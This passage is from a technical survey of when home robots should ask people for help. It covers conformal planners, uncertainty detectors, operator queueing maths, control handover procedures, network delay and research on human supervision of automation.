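Raising the target for correct plans from 85% to 95% multiplies CoFineLLM's questions almost tenfold. The hypothetical fleet of 100 home robots carries out 20,000 steps a day, so a question rate of 9.7% would mean about 1,940 questions a day, or roughly one per task. This comparison is rough because turning left in a grid is a much smaller step than grasping a plate. Plans were correct more often than required, at 97% for the 85% target and nearly 99% for the 95% target. A developer who tests the system may therefore find that a lower target is good enough and spares people many questions.

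Wang and colleagues also tested the planner on 80 missions that the guarantee does not cover. They used a different grid, with traffic cones and cars instead of keys and balls, and did not recalibrate the planner. The robot planned correctly in 98% of the missions and asked for help at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training. These results are encouraging, but the types of mission had not changed, and a new home may differ in more than its objects.

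### When the robot knows what to do but not how

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. A robot may be certain that the glass belongs in the dishwasher and still be unable to fit it into the rack.

ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, covers this case with two tests during the movement. The robot asks for help when the situation is novel, measured by how much several versions of the policy disagree. It also asks when the risk is high, measured by whether a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task has fallen too low. A narrow slot in a familiar rack may be risky without being novel, so a test for novelty alone would miss it. The developer sets a budget for how much of the time people should help,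 and the method derives its thresholds from that. The cost rule lets the number of calls vary to keep the risk acceptable. A budget fixes the number of calls instead, so a robot with a strict budget may carry on when it should ask for help if it meets more difficulties than usual.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) bases help requests on a VLA's uncertainty. The policy, π0-FAST, generates movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text. For each token, INSIGHT computes four measures of uncertainty, such as how widely the model's probabilities spread over the possible tokens. A small network uses these measures from the whole series to determine whether the robot should proceed or ask for help. Karli and colleagues trained one version on runs in which an expert had marked every step that needed help, and another on runs marked only as successes or failures.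 They also tested a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score. The robot was an arm performing tasks such as lifting a carrot in a toy kitchen.

| Detector | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run | Average step of the first request in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on marked steps | 0.71 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes only | 0.12 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
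| Conformal threshold on one score | 0.46 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

When the test runs resembled the training data, the version trained on marked steps found 78% of the steps that needed help, while the version trained on outcomes found only 19%. But at these rates, the fleet's 1,800 successful tasks a day would produce about 1,280 needless requests with the first version and 220 with the second. At 2 dollars a call and 40 dollars a failure, the extra 1,060 calls would be worth their cost only if the earlier and more frequent requests prevented at least 53 more failures a day. Karli and colleagues judged the requests by how well they matched the labels, so their results do not show how often a person answering a request could have prevented a failure.

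### Act, ask or learn

A robot that calls for help may need a person to answer a question or to steer its arm, and answering a question usually takes far less effort. Yuan and colleagues designed UPS, a five-step system that distinguishes between these two needs.

1. The policy proposes ten possible movements.
2. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, for example "the robot places the cup in the left bin".
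3. The system groups identical outcomes and adds the option "none of the above".
4. A vision-language model gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold determines which options remain.
5. If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a person steers the arm, and the system learns from the correction.

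The probabilities in the fourth step can be misleading when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A vision-language model will tend to rate them as acceptable, even though the user may be left-handed. UPS therefore has the model list the request's possible meanings, with a probability for each, before rating the outcomes. UPS also calibrates more strictly than KnowNo. KnowNo ensures that at least one acceptable option remains, while UPS aims to keep all of them so that the robot does not guess the user's preference.

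In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. Users gave 20 clear instructions, such as a request for the dirty bin, and 20 ambiguous ones, such as "move the cup to a bin". The calibration aimed for 85% reliability.

| System | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Selection by a vision-language model, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% |
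| UPS with questions to the user | 85% | 65% |
| UPS with questions, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Questions helped most where the instruction was unclear. Before learning, UPS chose an action and failed in three of the 40 trials, and rightly called for help in another six. After learning, it never called for help, and it acted and failed in six trials. These numbers are too small to prove a trend, but a developer should count confident failures, where the robot acts without calling for help and fails, separately. They can increase even as the success rate rises and calls for help fall.

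Yuan and colleagues also measured how much of each run a person had to control. On the cup task, the share was 6% for UPS, 10% for a method in which a person watches and steps in at will, and 16% for one that asks when several versions of the policy disagree. On a harder task, inserting a block, it was 5% for UPS and 6% for the method with a watching person, so the advantage nearly disappeared. The comparison favours systems that ask questions because it counts each question as a single time step of the robot's run, which may understate the burden on someone who has to stop cooking to answer.

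### The resident, the relative and the professional

Both h and c depend on who receives the call. The resident knows whether the glass is dirty and can answer in seconds, but may be asleep or unable to operate a screen. A daughter in another city knows where her father keeps his medicines, but may be at work. A professional operator can steer the arm at any hour, but costs money and has never seen the kitchen.

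In the early 2010s, the European research project SRS designed a robot for elderly people's homes and arranged such helpers in tiers. It planned separate interfaces for the residents, their relatives and a professional round-the-clock service. Under the cost rule, the robot should call the person for whom p·h·L − c is largest, rather than always start with the person with the lowest c. The robot can ask the resident which cup to use, but if its gripper is stuck in the dishwasher, it should call the professional service straight away, because failed attempts by others would waste time and try people's patience.

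*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) automates this choice for a nursing robot with one helper in the room and one at a remote screen. Its method, ARFA, describes each failure by the physical ability, thought and speed it requires, and keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each helper's ability on the same scales. A helper scores 1 on a scale if the requirement is below the lower estimate and 0 if it is above the upper one, and the score falls linearly between the two. ARFA combines these scores with the urgency of the failure and the helper's past speed, subtracts a penalty for the share of the work the helper has already done, and sends the failure to the helper with the highest result. It then updates its estimates based on whether the helper solved the problem in time.

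Twenty people tested the method in pairs. The robot collected medicines from shelves while both participants solved small Sudoku puzzles as their main task. From time to time the robot simulated a failure, such as a missed grasp or a box too large for its gripper.

| Measure | Random assignment | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures solved in time, both helpers | 69% | 85% |
| Failures solved in time, remote helper | 41% | 55% |
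| Failures solved in time, helper in the room | 99% | 100% |
| Total time the robot spent waiting or receiving help | 313 s | 258 s |
| Difference in working time between the helpers | 132 s | 34 s |

The participants solved Sudokus equally fast under both methods, so the robot's gain did not slow their main job. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and a simple rule that sends every oversized box to the person in the room might achieve much of the same improvement. The remote helpers' results matter more for home robots. Even when ARFA chose which failures to send them, they missed the time limit in 45% of cases, while the people in the room hardly ever did. A company therefore loses its most effective helpers if it relies only on remote operators, but it can rely on residents only when someone who can lift the box is at home.

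Experience also affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 participants recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel by setting a waypoint for the robot. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 participants with moderate experience and the five experienced ones. The novices reacted to visible signs such as a pause or a nearby wall. People who knew the robot's behaviour gave it more time to solve the problem and intervened closer to when it was actually stuck.

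If this pattern carries over to homes, a relative watching the robot will interrupt more tasks that it would have finished than a professional will. Intervening too early is wasteful when the robot hesitates over a plate, but it is better than intervening too late when the robot hesitates next to a toddler. The study had few experienced participants and no people in the robot's way, so it provides little evidence about dangerous situations. Jiang and colleagues see a need for both requests from the robot and unprompted interventions by people. A clear request helps an inexperienced helper, but a person who notices a danger should be able to intervene without waiting for one.

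### From robots per person to waiting times

Research on human-robot interaction uses a simple estimate of how many robots one person can serve, called fan-out. Let NT be the neglect time, during which a robot works acceptably without attention, and IT the interaction time it then needs from a person. Each robot occupies the person for IT out of every NT + IT minutes, so one person can serve at most

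FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1 robots.

In the hypothetical fleet, the monitor raises 270 alarms a day over 1,000 robot-hours, so a robot works for about 222 minutes between alarms on average. If each alarm takes an operator five minutes, one operator can handle about 45 robots (the fan-out). The 100 robots would therefore need 2.2 operators, or three in practice.

Fan-out assumes that the robots take turns. Real alarms arrive irregularly, so three may come within a minute and none in the next quarter of an hour. Telephone engineers solved the same problem long ago with a formula known as Erlang C. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies randomly around an average s, and that callers wait in order of arrival. If λ is the number of calls per minute, the workload is a = λ·s, the average number of operators that the calls keep busy. For m operators, the probability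 that a caller has to wait is

P = E / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + E), with E = (a^m/m!) · m/(m − a),

and the average wait over all callers is P·s/(m − a).

The fleet's 27 alarms an hour, at five minutes each, give a workload of 2.25 operators. With three operators, E is 7.59 and the other terms add up to 5.78, so P, the probability that an alarm has to wait, is 7.59/13.37, or 57%. The average wait is 0.57 × 5/0.75, or about 3.8 minutes.

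| Operators | Share of time busy | Robots that have to wait | Average wait | Robots that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | nearly all | grows all day | more and more |
| 3 | 75% | 57% | 3.8 minutes | 13% |
| 4 | 56% | 24% | 41 seconds | 0.7% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% | 10 seconds | below 0.1% |

Two operators can handle only 24 alarms an hour, so about 30 robots would be waiting by the end of the day. With three operators, one robot in eight stands still for more than ten minutes, even though three is enough by the fan-out formula and the operators are idle a quarter of the time. A fourth operator cuts the average wait by more than 80%. A manager who treats idle operators as waste will therefore employ too few, and robots will be stuck in people's kitchens waiting for help.

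Each call for help can also make other robots wait longer. With three operators, one more alarm an hour adds about 26 minutes to the robots' combined waiting time each hour. With four operators, it adds about four minutes. A fixed price of 2 dollars a call ignores this delay, so a robot should ask less readily about trivial matters when the operators are busy. False alarms add to the delay too. If the monitor could avoid all 90 of them, three operators would handle the remaining 18 alarms an hour with an average wait of 47 seconds, almost as short as if a fourth operator were added instead. In unfamiliar surroundings, the roughly 790 alarms a day calculated earlier would keep more than six operators busy.

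Large fleets use their operators more efficiently. Ten times as many robots would produce a workload of 22.5, which 25 operators could handle with an average wait of about a minute. The small fleet with three operators has more operators per robot and a much longer wait. The calculation still assumes that alarms are independent, which becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows.

### When many robots ask at once

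Suppose the fleet has four operators and the usual 270 alarms in a day, but 40 of the alarms come in the same minute because a software update makes the robots misjudge the height of tables. The operators still work 56% of the time, so the burst barely shows in the daily statistics. But four operators need ten rounds of five minutes to deal with the 40 robots, which wait over 22 minutes on average, and the last ones wait 45. Other alarms keep arriving at 23 an hour and join the end of the queue, which takes almost an hour and a half to clear.

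Driverless cars have already sent more requests for help than people could answer promptly. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. According to the operator Waymo, its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm first. Each request was reasonable for a single car, but the power cut caused a surge of them, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. A waiting kitchen robot usually doesn't block other people as a car in a traffic lane does, but home robots could cause a similar backlog if one event confused many of them.

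Adding operators is a poor way to handle rare surges. To respond to all 40 robots at once, the company would need 40 people on duty, who would be idle almost all the time. Three other measures cost less. The software can detect that many requests have the same cause and let an operator answer them together, for example by telling every affected robot to stop clearing tables until further notice. The queue can put urgent cases first, so that a robot holding a pan of hot soup does not wait behind 20 requests about misplaced cups. Most importantly, each robot needs a safe state that it can hold for hours without an answer, because an average wait of 41 seconds does not guarantee that every reply will arrive within a minute.

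### Watching screens for hours

The queueing calculation assumes that operators respond to alarms, but many also watch the robots' camera images. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) treats both arrangements as established practice, with some operators monitoring continuously and others looking at a robot only after an alert.

One person cannot continuously watch a whole fleet. An operator with 25 robots who looks at each for three seconds returns to the first after 75 seconds, too late to save a slipping glass. People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, participants watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and began to miss more of them within half an hour. An operator who responds only to alarms avoids this strain but never sees the 20 failures a day that the hypothetical monitor misses, so the household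 has to find them.

Zhou and colleagues study why operators shift their gaze from one robot to another. In their tool, Attune, an operator watches two robots, each shown in three video images, while a camera tracks the operator's gaze. Afterwards, the operator replays some of the gaze shifts and explains what caused them. A language model then suggests explanations for further shifts and summarises the patterns for the operator to check. Participants shared some patterns but not others, which suggests that no single screen layout will suit everyone.

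According to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite, four things influence where people look: how conspicuous something is, how likely an event is to happen there, how much the event matters, and how much effort it takes to look. Conspicuousness can work against safety, because a robot that waves its arm while folding a towel attracts more attention than one that moves a knife slowly past a child. Developers can therefore make robots with harmless tasks less eye-catching on the screen, or enlarge the image of the robot whose task is most dangerous. Zhou and colleagues used only two robots in their study, and attention may shift differently among 25.

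### Fewer requests and less practice

Corrections from operators can make later requests for help less frequent. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. A failure detector compares each run so far with recorded demonstrations and raises an alarm when the run resembles none of them. The robot's request then joins a queue, and the next idle operator takes the oldest request. Before the operator takes over, the robot moves back to a position from before the failure, while a person restores the scene, for example by putting spilled marbles back into a cup. The developers add the new recordings to the training data and retrain the policy.

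ARMADA was tested with real arms on pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method that requires a person to watch all the time. ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius at the start, partly because of the extra step of moving back, so its rate had further to fall. Its success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius.

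These gains depend on people in the room because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, somebody still has to reset the scene by hand. A remote operator cannot do that in a customer's kitchen. Some failures also persisted after retraining, mostly because the policy incorrectly estimated the mug's orientation or how deep the gripper sat in the cup. Correcting the robot's movements cannot fully fix these perception errors. The requests that remain after retraining may therefore be harder than average, and the assumed five minutes per alarm could become too short.

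Rarer failures may also leave operators less practised at handling real ones, even if they answer almost as many alarms. At a success rate of 99% per step, four operators each handle about 68 alarms in a full day, of which 45 are real. At 99.9%, the fleet produces 117 alarms, and two operators can answer them with an average wait of about a minute and a half. Each still handles about 59 alarms a day, but only nine are real. At 99.99%, each would handle about one real alarm a day. At these higher success rates, operators mostly practise dismissing false alarms, which is the wrong habit when a robot has trapped someone's hand.

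ARMADA's experiments measured how the robots improved, not how the operators' skills changed, so they don't show how serious the problem is. The arithmetic still suggests some precautions. A company can count the real failures each operator handles, rather than the alarms, and set a minimum. If an operator falls short, the company can add recorded or simulated failures to the normal queue, which would also show how often operators dismiss a real problem. One such exercise an hour for each of two operators would add ten minutes of work an hour in total, which the company has to include when deciding how many people to employ.

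## Remote control: handing the robot to a person and back

An operator who answers a help request may only have to name a cupboard, or may have to steer the gripper around a stuck plate. With more control, the operator can solve more kinds of problems, but the result depends more on the network and the operator's skill.

### Four degrees of control

| Degree | What the person sends | What the network has to deliver | What the person has to do |
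|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A choice, such as "dishwasher" | One picture and a short message, with seconds to spare | Understand the choice |
| Setting a waypoint | A place or path for the robot to follow | A picture that is still correct when the robot starts to move | Judge where there is room |
| Shared control | Continuous commands that software completes or corrects | Steady video and commands | Steer, and anticipate what the software will add |
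| Full teleoperation | Every movement | Fresh video and an uninterrupted stream of commands | Steer the whole robot and notice every contact |

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts which of 57 items a remote operator's screen should show. Five rated the items for remote driving and four for remote assistance, such as setting waypoints. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary), the ratings for driving were 0.22 higher on average. The steering angle scored 2.0 for driving and 1.5 for assistance, while maps scored higher for assistance. Nine experts are too few to confirm a pattern, but a similar one seems likely for robots in homes, where an operator setting waypoints needs a floor plan and one steering an arm needs to know how far each joint can still turn.

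In shared control, the person and the software act at the same time. The simplest version executes a weighted average,

a = (1 − m)·a_h + m·a_r,

where a_h is the operator's command, a_r is the policy's, and m lies between 0 and 1. At m = 0 the operator has full control, and at m = 1 the policy does. Averaging fails when there are two good solutions. If the operator steers to the left of a vase and the policy steers to the right, equal weights send the gripper into the vase.

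Dividing the robot's body between person and software avoids this conflict. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, timed people as they made a robot pick up an object from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time over 30 runs was 35.7 seconds when people used hand controllers for every part of the body. It fell to 26.7 seconds when software coordinated the waist. A headset that steered the base and head cut it further to 16.7 seconds, but that gain came from giving the person another input, not from automation.

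The equipment also limits how long an operator can work. In the same team's tests, people worked at an ordinary screen for an average of 62 minutes before reporting discomfort, but only 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. The headset average leaves out two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes.

### The handover, step by step

Wolf and Diermeyer's experts also laid out how a car should pass control to a remote operator and take it back. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues built a similar procedure into a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipes, described in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025). For a home robot with a stuck plate, the procedure has seven steps, and each can go wrong.

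1. The robot reaches a state it can hold, for example with the plate resting on the table. If it hands over while moving, the scene changes before the operator can act.
2. The robot sends its situation, including the failed step, the last few seconds of video and the position of its joints. A frozen image is especially dangerous because it looks like a quiet room, so the screen should show the age of every image.
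3. The operator connects and looks. Someone who has just dealt with three stuck plates may assume that this is the fourth and overlook a child's hand under the table.
4. Authority passes explicitly. The operator requests control, the software stops the policy, and the robot confirms the change. Without a confirmation, both may send commands, or each side may wait for the other to act.
5. The operator acts while the robot's own limits on force and speed stay active. People tend to watch the gripper and can miss what the elbow is about to hit.
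6. The operator brings the robot back to a safe state, and the software checks whether the policy can resume. This check may pass only because the arm is back where it was before the failure.
7. Authority returns, again with a confirmation, and the operator keeps watching for a while. An operator who disconnects immediately will not see the same failure happen again.

For step 3, Wolf and Diermeyer tested whether a simpler screen helps. In an online test with still photographs, 36 people monitored a self-driving car and then guided it with waypoints. They took 77 seconds on average with a screen that always showed everything, and 65 seconds with one that showed less until the car needed help. However, everyone used the simpler screen second, so they may have been faster because of practice.

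### Two controllers at once

If the operator pulls a plate towards its free edge while the policy keeps pulling at the stuck edge, a robot that executes whichever command arrived last will jerk between the two commands. Pagliara and colleagues prevent this by making authority exclusive, so that within any step the operator either supervises or has full control.

A system can enforce exclusive authority by numbering transfers of control consecutively. Each command carries the number of the transfer that gave its sender control, and the robot rejects commands with an old number. This blocks the remaining actions in the policy's last chunk as well as operator commands that arrive after control has returned to the policy. The expiry times described earlier would let some of these through, because a command from the wrong controller can be only a tenth of a second old.

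The arm can also jump when control is transferred. If the gripper points down while the operator holds the control stylus sideways, connecting the two directly would swing the arm round. In the bolting system, the operator connects the stylus only when its orientation matches the tool's. The arm's controller also discards target positions that are too far from the arm's current position.

### Returning to the state that caused the failure

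After a fault, the bolting system can go back to its last safe state and repeat the step. This helps if something jolted the arm, but not if the cause is still there. In one experiment, Pagliara and colleagues gave the arm a bolt position that was 4.3 centimetres off. The operator noticed the error on the camera image, stopped the arm and steered it to the bolt by hand. The arm would have missed again if it had repeated the step with the same estimate.

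Before a home robot's policy resumes, the software must confirm that something relevant has changed. It can test whether the next step's preconditions hold, whether the monitor's failure score has fallen, and how the new situation differs from the one that led to the alarm. If the plate is still on the same placemat in the same position, the policy will probably fail again, so the operator should finish the step manually and let the policy resume at the next one. Returning control to the policy at most once per step prevents the robot and operator from repeatedly handing control back and forth over the same plate.

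### Measured takeover times

Pagliara and colleagues timed the switch to manual control in 20 trials. It took 3 to 10 seconds from stopping the robot until the operator had effective control through a force-feedback stylus. One experienced operator performed every trial over a local network with almost no delay. The operator was already supervising the robot, so the times exclude waiting for an operator, connecting, and working out what is in an unfamiliar room.

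A ten-second switch would add only about 3% to the five minutes assumed earlier for each alarm. Solving the problem usually takes much longer than switching. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study at the Joint European Torus, a fusion research facility, where remote operators needed a median of 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on their experience. Individual complications, mostly small misalignments, caused delays of 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes. An operator who serves many robots would therefore gain more from a clearer picture of the problem than from a faster switch.

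Research on automated cars gives shorter times. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times do not apply to remote operators. The driver is already in the car, with a direct view of the road and the wheel within reach. A remote operator has to connect, work out which room and task the images show, and line up their hand with a robot arm in an unfamiliar posture. The driver also has to act quickly because the car is moving, while an operator can study a stationary robot for a minute. The review's takeover time also ends at the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%, whether or not the takeover succeeds.

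Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are skewed, with some people needing far longer than the average. This finding probably does carry over to service robots. A robot that stops waiting for its operator after the average time would cut off many people who were about to help.

### How delay adds up

During teleoperation, the operator sees where the robot was a moment ago and sends commands that reach it a moment later. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* gives a simple formula for the delay between a command and the image that shows its effect:

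T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max T_i + T_video.

T_ctrl is the time the command takes to reach the robot, T_proc is the delay from processing it, T_i is the response time of body part i, and T_video is the delay of the returning image. The maximum covers only the parts the task needs, because they move in parallel and the movement is complete when the slowest part finishes.

Suppose the command takes 40 milliseconds, processing 30, the arm 60, the gripper 120 and the video 100. Counting only the slower of the arm and gripper, the total is 40 + 30 + 120 + 100 = 290 milliseconds. Halving the gripper's delay would save 60 milliseconds, but halving the arm's would not change the total.

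A filter can delay the robot's movement considerably even when it takes little time to compute. The Maniformer team found filters that ran in less than 0.01 milliseconds but made the movement lag by more than 200 milliseconds. For example, a filter might remove hand tremor by averaging the last 400 milliseconds of movement. If the hand moves steadily, that average is its position about 200 milliseconds ago. Developers therefore have to measure the delay until the robot moves rather than the program's running time.

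### Experiments with added delay

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100, and measured average speed and how far the robot strayed from the route. Both worsened as the delay grew, and the first significant difference between neighbouring steps was between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

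A delay of 200 milliseconds may still be harmful. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily miss smaller effects, and brain activity associated with mental effort already changed between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500. But this only shows that performance had stopped getting much worse, and it was already poor by then.

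Delay affects precise tasks more. Operators in the Maniformer team's simulation moved a robot's hand to targets of different sizes, with ten trials per condition. For a 2-centimetre target, an added delay of 200 milliseconds doubled the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds, and 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up, and corrected. The team saw little benefit from reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds. This is a company team's own test, but it suggests that a link fast enough for driving a robot to the kitchen may be too slow for placing a glass in a narrow rack.

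Delay can also make control unstable without any human error. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the operator with an automatic controller that steered a simulated car from its camera images. Across 180 runs, the share of routes completed fell from 100% to below 50% as the one-way video delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds. The controller was correcting errors that had already changed, so the car swung from side to side. Extra delay in the commands made this worse.

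These limits depend on speed. At the target speed of 30 km/h, a car travels 1.9 metres in 225 milliseconds, while a home robot at 0.5 m/s travels 11 centimetres. Slowing down is therefore a sensible response to a poor link, and Chen's participants did so. The robot can also lower its own speed limit as the measured delay grows.

### Lost data and late data

A network can also lose messages or deliver them in the wrong order. Zhang, Liu and Kim (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality*, describe a robot arm that should copy a series of positions of the operator's hand. If one position never arrives, the arm stops and then jumps to the next. If a later position arrives before earlier ones, the arm moves to it first and then turns back, which takes it off the intended path. Sorting the positions by time prevents this, but the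 arm then has to wait for the missing ones.

How the robot should handle late or lost messages depends on what each message contains. If each one gives a complete target position, the robot can discard late messages and follow the newest. The arm then skips part of the path, which matters little at 30 messages a second unless the skipped part went around an obstacle such as a glass. If each message instead gives a relative movement, such as "one centimetre further left", a lost message leaves the arm a centimetre off until the operator notices.

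In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) varied latency and loss separately in simulation. Higher latency mainly made successful attempts slower. Moderate loss had little effect, but severe loss reduced the success rate. The earlier arithmetic for missing heartbeats explains why loss can have such a sudden effect. Suppose the operator sends 30 commands a second and the robot stops following them after half a second without one, which means 15 losses in a row. This practically never happens if the network loses a quarter of the commands at random, but if it loses 90%, any given series of 15 has a 21% chance of being lost completely.

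Software can hide some of these gaps. In the system Zhang, Liu and Kim propose, the robot fills in missing positions, while the operator's headset shows an estimate of the arm's current position. Such an estimate can be based on the operator's own movements, but it cannot show that a child has just reached into the scene.

### TEAR: moving authority as conditions change

TEAR (Task-Evidence Authority Routing) switches control between a human operator and a vision-language-action model (VLA) on the robot. The switching software also runs on the robot, so it still works when the link is down. It uses camera images and network measurements of latency, variation in latency, and lost commands. A vision-language model gives each image three scores for how well it matches prepared descriptions of progress, of the gripper engaging the target, and of known bad outcomes. A fourth score rises when successive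 images barely change, which may mean that the robot is stuck.

A small neural network takes the recent history of this evidence, the joint positions and the current controller as input, and computes a score for an upcoming handover. When the score reaches 0.40, authority switches to the other side. It can switch again only after the score has fallen below 0.30 and 20 updates have passed, which takes two thirds of a second on the real arm. This pause and the gap between the two thresholds prevent the chatter described earlier.

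Zhang and colleagues tested TEAR on two tasks, putting oranges on a plate in simulation and putting toy ducks on a plate with a real arm. They updated the network condition every eight seconds, and at the worst level no commands arrived. They ran each method ten times per setting.

| | Operator only | VLA only | TEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Success, real arm | 100% | 50% | 90% |
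| Share of control steps by the operator, simulation | 100% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Share of control steps by the operator, real arm | 100% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Average time of successful runs, simulation | 15.3 s | 33.4 s | 45.2 s |
| Average time of successful runs, real arm | 28.3 s | 59.5 s | 63.7 s |

Across the two settings, TEAR succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the VLA alone in 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the operator alone succeeded at least as often, despite the bad network, and finished much faster. Switching therefore reduced human control but was no more reliable than teleoperation. It may also save less work than it appears to in the table, because an operator who has to take over within a moment must keep watching during the other 73% to 80% of the steps.

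The switching is still unreliable. During the real trials, a supervisor switched authority by hand four times, compared with 18 automatic switches. In a separate test on recordings with seven handovers by an expert, the switching network found only two and predicted about four that did not match. The connection had clearly worsened before the expert handed over to the VLA, but none of the visual scores had changed significantly before the expert took control back. TEAR thus has better evidence for when to hand control to the VLA than for when to return it to a person.

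TEAR also leaves out most of the handover procedure. The same score triggers switches in both directions, and the rule does not separately check that the link works before the operator takes control. The neural network has to learn this check from examples. For a home robot, a fixed rule should block the transfer if the operator's commands are not arriving, and put the robot into a safe state if the policy cannot continue either.

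### When the person is wrong

Handing over control helps only if the person does better than the robot. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and took over when it was failing or making too little progress. To judge their corrections, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate how quickly each action would lead to success.

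By this measure, the human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% of corrections for the least successful participant and 69.9% for the most successful. In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended further from its goal than it started. People also tended to step in after progress had stalled rather than at the first bad action.

These figures need some caution because the judge was itself a learned model and may have underrated solutions that differed from its own, such as grasping an object from the other side. The participants could also control only the position of the hand and the gripper. The score measures progress rather than safety, so someone who pulls the arm back from a child would score poorly for the right decision, because the arm moves away from its goal. Still, the results contradict the common assumption that a correction shows the robot what it should have done.

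A robot that learns from its operators therefore should not simply copy them. Q-OIL rewards the robot for trying the corrected actions. It also uses a separate estimate, based only on whether the task succeeds, to keep this reward from making the steps before the takeover look good too. With Q-OIL, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. With a method that combined copying and learning from success, it never completed the task.

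The operator's commands need the same physical limits as the policy's. Pagliara and colleagues pushed a misaligned tool against a bolt 20 times each with a stiff controller and one that yields to contact. The yielding controller reduced the average peak force from 163 to 50 newtons. The arm followed a fixed path in this test, but a yielding controller would reduce the force of an operator's mistake in the same way. Such limits do not prevent every failure. One of the 20 trials in which the operator tightened the bolt under manual control failed because the arm hit itself. The operator did not notice, although the screen showed the arm's full posture.

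### Bainbridge's argument and the replies to it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who therefore get the most difficult cases. These people also lose the routine work that kept them in practice, and they lose track of the situation. Bainbridge observed that operators of industrial plants would arrive before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who takes over only after an alarm cannot do. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A home robot that retries every failed grasp without reporting it may conceal a worn gripper until the retries fail too.

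She concluded that the most successful automation may require the most training for people, because they so rarely have to step in. Likewise, in the hypothetical fleet, there were fewer real failures per operator as the policy improved.

Bainbridge herself recommended that operators control the system by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot include faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. An operator of home robots could, for instance, clear a few tables a day by remote control from start to finish. This takes longer than letting the policy do it, and a company under pressure to cut costs may drop the practice first.

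Another option is to give the operator simpler tasks. Choosing a cupboard or setting a waypoint requires less manual skill than steering an arm. But the operator still has to judge what the robot can do, and operators who mostly answer questions get even less practice for the times when they have to steer. Better displays also have limits, as the unnoticed collision in the bolting study shows. Software that stops the arm before its elbow hits something would protect an unpractised operator better than another display.

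Unlike aircraft and many of the other systems Bainbridge had in mind, a wheeled home robot can usually put down a plate and stand still while it waits for help. This gives the operator time to understand the scene and the option of giving up. If the plate remains stuck after a careful attempt, the operator can leave it on the table and tell the household. A humanoid that is losing its balance cannot stop and wait, so it depends on its automatic fallback.

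## What robots record and what deployments have reported

A learned policy, an automatic fallback and a remote operator may all move a robot's arm within a minute of a failed grasp. If a glass breaks, the household wants to know which of them dropped it, and the developer wants to know whether other robots will do the same. Observability is how well people can tell from live and recorded data what the robot did and why. Companies also use this data to produce the figures that describe how independent their robots are.

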